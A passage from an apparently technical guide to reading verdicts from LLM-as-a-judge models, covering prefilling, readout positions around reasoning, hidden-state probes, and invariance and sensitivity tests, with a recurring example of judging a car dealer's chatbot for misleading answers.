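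Newer models follow format instructions better than older ones like Llama 2, but the Qwen3 judges' failures on JudgeBench show that the problem still occurs.

### Prefilling the answer

One remedy is to write the beginning of the judge's reply, a technique called *prefilling*. The evaluator places a phrase after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the judge continues as if it had written the phrase itself. Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on eight open models and 14 multiple-choice benchmarks, using the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" followed by a space. They measured how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter:

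| Model | Benchmark | Valid first token, no prefill | Valid first token, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | MMLU | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | MMLU | 10.7% | 41.2% |
| Ministral 8B | Social IQa | 94.3% | 71.5% |

Prefilling solved the problem for two of these models, but Phi-4 still failed to produce a valid letter on most questions. Ministral 8B did worse with prefilling on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations. The space at the end of the phrase may have contributed to the failures, for the reasons given in the previous section, but Cappelletti and colleagues didn't test this separately.

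Prefilling raised the average accuracy of forced reads for all eight models, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. But on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. Asking in the prompt for only an option letter was less dependable than prefilling. On MMLU, this instruction worked almost as well for Gemma 2 9B, but it lowered Ministral 8B's accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%. The exact wording of the prefill usually made little difference across ten versions.

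Cappelletti and colleagues compared prefilled reads with freely written answers only by accuracy, and for judges this is the main gap in the evidence. Two readouts can be equally accurate and still disagree on many items, as Mixtral's results illustrate. Prefilled reads were also noticeably less accurate than written answers on MathQA and ARC Challenge, where a model benefits from working through the problem first.

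A prefill makes the judge answer immediately, but that answer may differ from the one it would have reached on its own. Villuri and colleagues suggest prefilling as a remedy but haven't tested it, so nobody has shown that it removes slot locking. The evaluator should repeat the paired test with the prefill, but take the written verdicts from the original prompt. If the forced read now returns a verdict token every time but still flips on most of the formerly non-compliant pairs, the prefill has only hidden the problem.

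Prefilling is also unavailable on many current commercial judges. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 onwards return an error if a request ends with a partly written reply. Anthropic recommends structured outputs instead, which constrain the reply to a fixed format. If the format contains only a verdict, this is a forced read again. Ayyagari used a format with an explanation first and the verdict after it, so the judge could still reason before deciding. Failures to extract a verdict fell from about 24% to almost zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (A judge that reasons at length needs a different readout position, which the next section discusses.)

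### Generating only when the first token isn't a verdict

Villuri and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less compute, the mixed readout from their flip-rate comparison. The software reads the first token and stops if it is a verdict token. Otherwise, the judge writes a full reply and a parser extracts the verdict. Across their ten conditions, 1,678 of 11,596 presentations required written replies, so 85.5% did not. That share was 58.9% in the least compliant condition and 100% where the judge always led with a verdict token.

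The method removes the slot-locked reads but does not fix the second failure, so between 0 and 5.5% of first-token verdicts will still differ from the written ones. It can also leave items unscored. When a reply could not be parsed, Villuri and colleagues gave the judge a second, longer attempt, which recovered a verdict in 95% of cases for Qwen3 8B but only 54% for Qwen3 1.7B.

The rule checks only the most likely token, which may have a probability of 0.4. Also requiring a verdict mass of at least, say, 0.9 would send more doubtful items to a written reply. The evaluator can choose this threshold by checking how often the two readouts disagree at each level of verdict mass in the paired sample.

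The mixed readout suits evaluators who need a verdict for each item better than those who need a graded score, because a written "No" can't be placed on the same scale as a P(Yes) of 0.12 without further assumptions. If deceptive answers lead to written replies more often than honest ones, the two groups will also be measured differently. Each item's record should therefore include the readout that produced its verdict, so that the evaluator can compare the groups again using written verdicts alone.

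## Choose the position when the judge reasons before answering

A judge that reasons at length before its verdict has no single obvious readout position. Suppose the judge of the car dealer's chatbot writes 200 tokens about the repair record and then "Verdict: Yes". The evaluator could read the score before the first of those tokens, partway through them, just before "Yes", or after an explanation that follows the verdict.

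| Position | What a reading there can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Last token before the reasoning | Which verdict the judge leans towards without reasoning | Whether the reasoning will change it |
| Inside the reasoning | When the final verdict becomes predictable | Whether the judge has settled on a verdict or is only about to mention it |
| Just before the verdict word | Which verdict this particular reasoning led to | How close the judge came to another verdict |
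| After the verdict | Whether the explanation fits the verdict | How the judge reached it |

### When the verdict word only repeats the conclusion

A reading taken just before the verdict word can contain almost no information, even though that position looks like the natural choice. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied judges that check a claim against evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supports, refutes, not enough information, or conflicting. The main test used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset that labels 150 of them as conflicting. One claim labeled conflicting is "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges answered "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96.

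Xu calls this error cherry-pick override because the judge picks one direction when the evidence points both ways. Four recent judges made it on 21.3 to 48.0% of the 150 claims, even though their prompt encouraged the "conflicting" verdict, with four conditions for choosing it and three worked examples. When the prompt only named and briefly described the verdicts, the rates rose to between 59 and 64%.

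Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been a close second, and first told the judge to answer with a single letter. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of words. The other three verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, or probabilities below one in ten billion. The letter also wasn't always the first token.

Xu then went back to the original prompt, which required the judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields were its reasoning, then its verdict, then its confidence. At the token that begins the verdict, the alternatives were now the other verdict words, as intended, but the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998 over 279 responses. The judge overrode a conflict in 57 of these responses, and "conflicting" was not among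 the 20 most likely tokens in any of them.

Xu concludes that the reasoning field had already determined the verdict, so the verdict token only copied it. A score read at that token has a verdict mass close to 1 and agrees with the written verdict, so it would pass the checks described so far.

Xu didn't run the same judge without the reasoning field, but Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) made this comparison with other judges in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They measured the standard deviation of each judge's probability distribution over the permitted scores, with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench, the average was 0.039 with a brief explanation first and 0.103 without one. When it ranked pairs, the averages were 0.002 and 0.065. The explanation narrowed the distribution in every setting they measured.

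The judge's uncertainty may still be there, in the choice of reasoning. If $r$ stands for a reasoning text that the judge could write, then

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid r)$$

A reading at the verdict word gives $P(\text{Yes} \mid r)$ for the one reasoning text $r$ that the judge happened to write, and this is nearly always close to 0 or 1. To estimate the overall probability of "Yes", the evaluator has to sample the reasoning several times and count the verdicts. If 14 of 20 replies end in "Yes", the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. That takes 20 full replies for each item.

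Near-certainty at the verdict word also doesn't show that the rating is accurate. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, judges analysed an image before rating an answer about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 0.99 of its probability on one rating in 83.0% of cases, but its ratings matched the human ratings in 32.1% of cases.

The hidden state at this position can hold more information than the verdict tokens do. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small judges reason briefly about a pair of responses, state their confidence and then name the better one. They trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the verdict to predict whether the verdict would flip if the two responses swapped places. With Qwen3 8B, the probe ranked a pair that flipped above one that didn't 85.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% for a predictor based on the gap between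 the verdict logits. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.1% and 51.8%. Shaik and colleagues point out that these results don't show that the judge uses the information.

They extracted the hidden states afterwards, by replaying the saved tokens through the model, and confirmed that the replay gave the same verdict for every pair they analysed. Anyone who stores long replies and probes them later needs that check.

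### Finding the score in a long reply

Reasoning about a chart or a repair record is full of digits, so a program that looks for a rating from 1 to 5 can easily stop at the wrong one. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* applies three rules in order:

1. Look for "Score:", which the prompt told the judge to write on its own line, and take the first digit from 1 to 5 after it.
2. If that is missing, look for the word "score" or "rating" with a digit close behind.
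3. If that fails too, scan backwards from the end and take the last token that is a digit from 1 to 5.

The first rule was enough for at least 95% of the replies from two of the three judges. The backward scan is the riskiest rule because it would extract a 5 from "I'd give this a 4 out of 5". About 1% of the reasoning texts from Phi-4, the third judge, required the scan.

The researchers checked 100 random replies per judge by hand and found no errors. But a random sample of 100 would contain only about one reply that needed the backward scan, so the check hardly tested that rule. An evaluator should record which rule found each score and read a separate sample of the replies that the last two rules handled. Searching for the last "Score:" in the reply is also safer than searching for the first, because a judge may write the word while planning its answer.

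### Ask a fresh question about the evidence

Since the verdict token did not help, Xu asked each judge a new question in a separate call. The judge saw the claim and evidence again, but not its earlier verdict or the list of possible verdicts. It had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each. If it gave no quotation for one side, Xu counted that side as absent.

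A judge might answer "yes" to such a question whatever the evidence, or miss conflicts that it had noticed before. Xu therefore fixed three conditions before making the first call, which do the work of a manipulation check:

- The judge says yes on at least 0.70 of the conflicting claims that it had itself called conflicting.
- It says yes on fewer than 0.50 of the one-sided claims that it had judged correctly.
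- The rate of yes answers differs between the overridden claims and those one-sided claims, with a 95% interval that excludes zero.

Two of the four judges passed. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims where it had overridden one (65.9%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45 (62.2%). On one-sided claims, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. In most of the overridden cases, the judge could quote the evidence on both sides but had still returned a single direction.

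The other two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, failed the first condition, with rates of 0.564 and 0.538, but met the other two. Xu drew no conclusion about these judges. An evaluator who had looked only for a difference between overridden and one-sided claims would have accepted all four judges.

The main limit, which Xu states, is that the question directs the judge's attention to the structure of the evidence. A "yes" shows that the judge can recognize the conflict when asked, but it doesn't prove that the same internal state was active while the judge produced the verdict.

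A further test avoids part of this problem. Xu had the judges list the supporting and refuting evidence, then give a verdict with the list in context. When GPT-5.6 Terra still overrode a conflict, its list contained opposing evidence in 18 of 27 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5's did in 23 of 33. These rates are close to the earlier ones, which Xu takes as strong support for the fresh question. I give that less weight because a rate based on 27 claims has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

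All these counts also depend on the dataset's labels. In a trial, two people labelled 20 of the claims and agreed on 10, none of which they considered conflicting.

For the car dealer's chatbot, the evaluator could ask a fresh question that doesn't mention deception, such as what a buyer would believe about the car's accident history after reading the answer. The evaluator can then compare the judge's reply with the repair record.

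### The same model on two serving routes

The provider Xu used for gpt-oss-120b in the main experiment doesn't return log-probabilities, so the JSON test used another provider. The model identifier, prompt and claims were the same, and both providers always picked the most likely token. They still gave different verdicts on 62 of 279 claims, or 22%. The judge overrode 48.3% of conflicting claims with the original provider and 38.8% with the other.

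Variation between runs may explain some of this, since Xu didn't repeat the test on either route. Ayyagari's commercial judges changed at most about 10% of their verdicts between identical runs, though those were different models. The changes in Xu's test were also lopsided, with 28 verdicts moving from a direction to "conflicting" and only 5 moving the other way. Xu doesn't identify the cause. When a judge reasons before answering, a small numerical difference can change an early word, which can then change everything after it.

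An evaluator should therefore take the token probabilities and the written verdict from the same call. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should first compare the two routes on the same items. It also helps to switch off automatic fallback to other providers, as Xu did, and to save the provider's name with each verdict.

### Before the reasoning

If reasoning rarely changes the judge's verdict, reading the score before the judge reasons saves nearly all the computation that the reasoning would take. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested how well a model's final answer can be predicted before it reasons. They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible or whether some behaviour is socially acceptable. They ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step:"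 and took the hidden state at the colon.

Their probe was simple. On 500 training questions, they averaged the hidden states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", and subtracted one average from the other. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the hidden state pointed in that direction. AUC is the chance that a question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores above one it answers "no". Here are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

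| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Sports | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The final answer was hardest to predict where reasoning helped most. The AUC on logical deduction was between 0.688 and 0.778 for the other four models.

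However, a predictable answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task where prediction was nearly perfect. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction also often reversed the answer. But they applied the push at every token after the prompt, so this experiment doesn't show that the state at the colon determined the answer by itself.

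The evaluator can find out whether judging deception is more like the anachronism task or the logic task by running the same paired test as for forced reads, taking P(Yes) before the reasoning. I expect good agreement on plainly false answers and worse agreement on true but misleading ones, where the judge has to work out what the buyer would infer.

### During the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, from many points in their reasoning. They used three methods: applying a probe to the hidden states so far, cutting off the reasoning and forcing the model to answer, and asking another model whether the text so far indicated an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the text indicated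 an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

Probes that read the hidden state of a single token performed near chance throughout. The successful probes combined the hidden states of all the reasoning so far. Forcing the judge to answer avoids this difficulty and needs no training, so it is easier than using a probe.

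A comparison between early and late positions should use the same items at both. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the reasoning for most of the easy ones has ended by the 500th token. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, attributes a drop in a probe's accuracy to this kind of selection.

A more basic problem with probing in the middle of reasoning is that the probe may detect the answer the judge is about to mention instead of the one it will reach. Before a judge writes "One could argue that the answer is No, because every statement in it is true", its hidden state must contain what it needs to produce "No", even if it will conclude "Yes". Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, using cases where Qwen3.5 4B named a wrong candidate before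 it first named the right one and eventually solved the puzzle. At the token just before the wrong name, one probe identified the name about to appear 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%). Another probe, trained to find the final answer from the same hidden states, was right 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%).

The probe identified the final answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before it appeared in the conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before. A researcher who tested only the later position could easily have mistaken the high figure for evidence of a decision.

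Han and colleagues also report the opposite result. In Qwen3 8B's reasoning about MMLU questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23.0 points. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. In both cases, the remedy is to train a second probe on the next verdict word that the judge will mention and compare the two probes at the same positions.

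### Verdict first or explanation first

The evaluator can also ask for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. The verdict token comes right after the prompt, so its probabilities can't reflect a conclusion the judge has already written, and the software can stop generating after one token.

Studies disagree about whether scoring without reasoning first improves the verdicts. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed more closely with human annotators when it gave its score first, and used 10 tokens per judgement instead of about 150. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent on both its easy and its hard test sets when they had to give a verdict without any explanation.

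The format of the task explains some of the disagreement. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used expected scores, judges that scored responses did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. For example, leaving out the explanation raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%. When the judges had to name the better of two responses, the smaller ones usually needed the explanation. Prometheus 2 7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it had to answer without explaining first. That is well below chance, so the readout may have failed, as it did when Girrbach and colleagues asked Prometheus for a verdict with no explanation.

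*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three output formats for two judges that checked answers to medical and scientific questions: a verdict followed by a critique, a critique followed by a verdict, and a verdict alone. The verdict followed by a critique had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. In seven of the eight, the critique also supported the verdict more often when it came after the verdict than when it came before.

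Better support isn't evidence that the critique describes how the judge reached its verdict. A judge that has already written "True" can produce reasons for "True". Explanations written before the verdict can also be unreliable. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) kept a set of summaries the same and changed only their labels, and the judges' rankings and explanations shifted towards the labels. This shift was considerably smaller when the judges had to commit to their evidence before scoring and ranking the summaries.

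Listing the evidence first can also change a judge's verdicts. When Xu tried it with GPT-5.6 Terra, the judge overrode 17 fewer conflicts but wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. An evaluator who reorders the prompt to get a better readout position therefore needs to compare the old and new written verdicts before adopting the new order.

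## Change the format, then the content, and see what moves the reading

After comparing different readings of the same text, the evaluator edits the text and checks whether the reading changes when it should. The experiment has two arms. In the *format arm*, the evaluator changes only the form of the input, such as the chat template, answer labels, rating scale or layout, so the correct verdict stays the same. In the *content arm*, the evaluator makes the smallest edit that reverses the correct verdict. A sound reading changes only in the content arm.

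### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a number for each arm. Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ the same text after an edit $T$. *Invariance*, $S$, is the share of format edits that leave the verdict alone, and *sensitivity*, $R$, is the share of content edits that change it:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \;\text{ over format edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \;\text{ over content edits}$$

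Whether an edit counts as format or content depends on what the judge is assessing. Making an answer friendlier is a format edit for a judge of deception but a content edit for a judge of tone. The size of the edit doesn't matter, since rewriting a whole paragraph can preserve its meaning, while adding a single "not" can reverse it.

Suppose the evaluator of the car dealer's chatbot takes 100 conversations and counts the verdict as Yes when P(Yes) is above 0.5. Each conversation gets one format edit, such as asking for "A" or "B" instead of "Yes" or "No", or setting out the repair record as a table. It also gets one content edit, which either adds the collision to a misleading answer or removes it from an honest one. Here are invented results for three readings:

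| Reading | Verdicts unchanged, format arm | Verdicts changed, content arm | $S$ | $R$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 96 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Constant (always "No") | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Erratic (a coin toss) | 52 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

An evaluator who ran only the format arm would pick the constant reading, which doesn't depend on the conversation. The content arm alone would make the erratic reading appear to catch half of the changes, although it moved almost as often after edits that changed nothing important. Any reading that reacts equally to both kinds of edit has $R = 1 - S$. Averaging the two numbers doesn't distinguish the constant reading from the erratic one, because both get practically the same average. Chen and colleagues prove that neither number limits the other, so a judge can be perfectly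 invariant and still miss every change in content.

$R$ includes changes in the wrong direction, such as when a judge answers "No" to a misleading answer and then "Yes" once the answer mentions the collision. The evaluator should therefore also count how many changes ended at the correct verdict. Both numbers should be reported with the average change in P(Yes), because the verdict stays the same unless P(Yes) crosses 0.5. With 100 edits, an $R$ of 0.88 has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points.

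### Templates that changed the score

Changing only the format, by adding a chat template, can be enough to spoil a reading. *TOPReward* tracks a robot's progress by the log-probability of "True", which it reads for longer and longer parts of a video. If the robot succeeds, the score should climb, so the metric is the rank correlation between time and score. It is 1 if every score is higher than the one before, near 0 if time and score are unrelated, and −1 if the score falls throughout.

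The drop from 0.947 to 0.269 mentioned earlier was for Qwen3-VL-8B on videos of a two-armed robot, the worst of three datasets. On the other two, the correlation fell from 0.943 to 0.528 and from 0.946 to 0.703, so the average fell from 0.945 to 0.500. The correlation for Molmo2-8B fell less, from 0.652 to 0.523.

These figures don't show what the template changed. It may have made the model more likely to open with some other word, which lowers a score that isn't renormalized. Saving the verdict mass for each reading would have tested this.

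A high correlation isn't enough either, because a score that rose with the length of the video would get a perfect 1. *TOPReward* addresses this with a test that changes the content, pairing 150 videos of successful attempts with instructions for other tasks. The average log-probability fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which is a typical drop in probability from about 0.19 to 0.006. This test didn't use the template, so it's unclear whether the template also weakens the response to a wrong instruction.

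Reward models are sensitive to templates too. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five of them on ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements with known answers. In one part of the dataset, the situations come in pairs, and a reward model is right if it scores the more pleasant one higher. The user's turn contained the question "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", and the assistant's turn contained the situation, as if it were the reply. Accuracy ranged from 0.417 to 0.585, where chance is 0.5. INF-ORM-70B, which had the best score on RewardBench, was the least accurate of the five.

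Ghazaryan and Dönmez then replaced the question with a request to describe a pleasant situation in the first person. Accuracy rose to between 0.693 and 0.787, and INF-ORM-70B rose from 0.417 to 0.693. A similar change had a larger effect on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, where INF-ORM-70B rose from 0.394 to 0.996. On long Reddit posts about moral problems, all five models stayed near chance with either wording.

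### What happens when the top score is 7.2

Changing the rating scale can change a judge's score, even after every score is converted to run from 0 to 100. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested thirteen scales, some common (0 to 5, 0 to 100) and some unusual (0.74 to 1.48). The prompt asked the judge for a single number between a minimum and a maximum, and only those two limits changed. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 14.2% of converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the converted 0-to-5 score for the same answer. If a difference of up to 10 points counts as no change, $S$ is 0.858.

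Some of this is rounding. A judge that sticks to whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 5 can't give anything between 80 and 100 after conversion, while on a scale from 0 to 100 it can give a 92. Rounding can't explain what happened when the researchers moved the limits of a scale by a fraction of a point. In this comparison the reference is the 0-to-100 scale, and the disagreement rates are averages over six benchmarks:

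| Scale | Scores more than 10 points off | Most frequent score | Same score after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 16.0% | 7.0 | 100 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% | 7.0 | 80 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 15.9% | 4.0 | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% | 4.6 | 90 |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 12.1% | 2.04 | 100 |

On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 58.5% of answers exactly 7.0. It evidently treated 7 as a top mark, but 7 converted to only 80. The figure for 3.7 to 4.7 is less certain, because a 4.6 is exactly 10 points below full marks and tiny rounding errors could affect whether it counts. Odd limits did no harm when the judge used the true maximum, as it mostly did when that maximum was 2.04.

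Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer greatly reduced disagreement where answers were clearly right or wrong. On MATH-500's mathematics problems, disagreement for the 6.2–7.2 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts, disagreement fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "fully correct" means little there. Ratings of deception are probably closer to the open-ended case.

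How much a change of scale matters depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. Kim and colleagues scored answers from eight models on several scales. On Arena-Hard, the scale from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the average score by 9.8 points compared with 0 to 5, but the eight models stayed in the same order. A leaderboard ranking would therefore stay the same, but the result of a rule such as "below 30 counts as misaligned" might change. The effect also varied widely between judges. Switching between these two scales changed 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores on science and mathematics questions by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

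### Find out how much moves when nothing changes

As with written verdicts, some readings change even when the input doesn't. The evaluator should therefore score the unedited items twice and use the agreement between the two runs as the benchmark for $S$.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez re-scored identical inputs with a different batch size. This changed 2 to 20% of the reward models' decisions on WinoGender, a test with sentences that differ only in gendered words. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9 to 32%. So for the noisiest models, much of the instruction's apparent effect could be numerical noise.

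*JudgeSense* (2026) includes this baseline by comparing each judge's agreement across reworded requests with its agreement when the same request is repeated. Rewording still lowered agreement on all four tasks across 25 judges. The largest drop was 0.181, on the task with ordered ratings, and the next largest was 0.057. Kim and colleagues have no such baseline, so their 14.2% includes whatever would have changed on a second run with the same scale.

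An $S$ measured for one judge doesn't carry over to another. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the prompt format moved one judge's agreement with the benchmark by more than 5 percentage points, while changing the sampling temperature moved it by at most 0.6. When a different judge scored a different model, the format effect changed in size, and on hard questions it also changed direction.

### A new format may be a new task

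The main objection to the format arm is that changing the format can also change the judge's task, as it did with Ghazaryan and Dönmez's two prompts. A description of a pleasant afternoon is a good reply to a request for one but a strange reply to a yes-or-no question, and a reward model trained on ordinary conversations may score it low after the question for that reason. Replacing the question with the request fixed the task, so the jump in accuracy isn't evidence that the model reacts erratically to wording.

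*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and treats any restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. Its invariance check uses only typos, line breaks and synonyms. That avoids the objection, but the check would miss the failures described above because it leaves the template and scale unchanged. Those are what change when an evaluator switches to another model or copies a prompt from another study.

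Human labels can often show whether an edit changed the task. If people answer the two versions of the input differently, the edit doesn't belong in the format arm. If their answers are the same but the judge's reading moves, the reading is wrong in at least one of the formats, and the evaluator can find out which by comparing each reading with the labels. ETHICS comes with such labels, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez could conclude that the near-chance results came from the evaluation format and not from poor ethical judgement.

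Another of their tests has no correct answers to check against. It measures how often a reward model prefers an irrelevant sentence to one that fits the context but repeats a stereotype. InternLM2-7B preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs, but in only about 13% with a prompt to continue the text. Either number could be reported as the model's tendency to avoid stereotypes, and without labels the data can't show which is right.

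To locate the problem, the evaluator can also collect the judge's written verdicts in both formats. If the verdicts stay the same while P(Yes) moves, the fault lies in the P(Yes) readout. If both move, either the judge itself responds to the format or the task has changed, and the evaluator needs human labels to tell which. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) shows how much the choice of readout can matter. When a program extracted answers with rigid rules, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. When another language model read the same answers, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy shrank to 0.17. Other cases are harder. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces some format effects to the step where the network turns its assessment into an answer.

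The evaluator can also run the content edits in each format. If $R$ is 0.88 with "Yes" and "No" but 0.40 with "A" and "B", and $S$ is similar in both formats, "Yes" and "No" are the better choice. As with any revised measure, the final figures should come from fresh conversations.

### Minimal edits that should change the verdict

Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough test of changing the content. They studied judgments of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) had already combined edits that should flip a judge's decision with layout changes that shouldn't, so Chen and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that they know of no earlier measurement of a judge's sensitivity. Their advance was to have people decide which edits change the correct verdict.

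The content edits changed either the scope or the strength of a claim. *Scope* edits make a claim cover more cases, as when "the inspection found no fault in the brakes" becomes "the inspection found no fault in the car". *Strength* edits keep the cases the same and make the claim more certain, as when "the brakes should last another year" becomes "the brakes will last another year". The format edits changed layout, formality, clause order and length.

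One language model wrote the edits, keeping each sentence within 10% of its original length. A model from a different family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three annotators then saw each pair of sentences in random order, without knowing which was the edit, and said which sentence overstated the evidence. A type of edit counted only if the annotators agreed on at least 75% of comparisons. Overall they agreed on 85.2%. Of the 288 content edits, 246 were kept because most annotators confirmed the intended change.

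Both the format edits and the content edits needed a human check. In an early version, a model screened the content edits and rejected all 12 verified strength edits, each time writing that the text had changed but that the change didn't matter. With those edits removed, judges that also disregarded changes in strength would have appeared sensitive to content.

In the format arm, the generator padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In 67.4% of the first 46 padded sentences, most annotators saw a change in meaning. A filter for such phrases lowered this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about the two kinds of edit that lengthen a sentence, so Chen and colleagues dropped both. That left 96 of 190 format edits. Their value of $S$ therefore covers layout, formality and word order but not length, which is the best-known surface bias of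 language model judges.

The seven judges came from different developers and belonged to neither of the model families that wrote and checked the edits. Each gave a graded score, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned it into a verdict. A cut-off that rarely lets the verdict change raises $S$ and lowers $R$, so the worse of two judges can easily show the higher $R$ at default settings. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the judges at cut-offs that kept $S$ at 0.90 or above.

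On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. The judges changed their verdicts almost six times as often after content edits as after format edits, so they did respond to content, but they missed about two thirds of the changes that people had confirmed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an $R$ of 0.561 and an $S$ of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout did worst, with an $R$ of 0.093, but its $S$ of 0.979 would have ranked it above Claude Haiku 4.5 in a study of format alone.

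Some of the insensitivity may come from the scores rather than the judgement behind them. GLM 4.7 Flash, with an $R$ of 0.168, used its scale so coarsely that only two cut-offs were usable, and a small change in its assessment might not show. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, even at temperature 0. Such noise can raise $R$, although it would also have changed verdicts in the format arm, where only about 8% changed.

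### Judges notice wider claims more than stronger ones

The judges changed their verdicts after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. The gap of 12.1 percentage points has a 95% interval of 5.2 to 18.9, and it has the same sign for all seven judges, though for Llama 4 Scout it is only 0.3 points. The types of edit vary a good deal within each kind:

| Edit | Kind | $R$, average of seven judges |
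|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 0.445 |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 0.379 |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 0.210 |

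Removing the conditions is a strength edit, but judges noticed it more often than two of the scope edits. Chen and colleagues report that a different grouping of the seven types, which they devised after seeing the data, explains 50% of the variance instead of 40%. The particular edits that judges miss are therefore a safer guide than the two categories. Chen and colleagues also state in the abstract that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a writer is told to be accurate, but they list that experiment in the results section as not yet run.

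Chen and colleagues took their items from four domains but don't report results by domain, and nobody has repeated the test for deception. If the pattern holds for deception, a judge of the car dealer's chatbot would tend to miss the difference between "I have no record of an accident" and "It has never had an accident". An evaluator can check this by including several types of content edit and reporting $R$ for each, since an average would hide the difference if a judge caught every omitted collision but missed every omitted hedge.

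### Labels that surface form can predict

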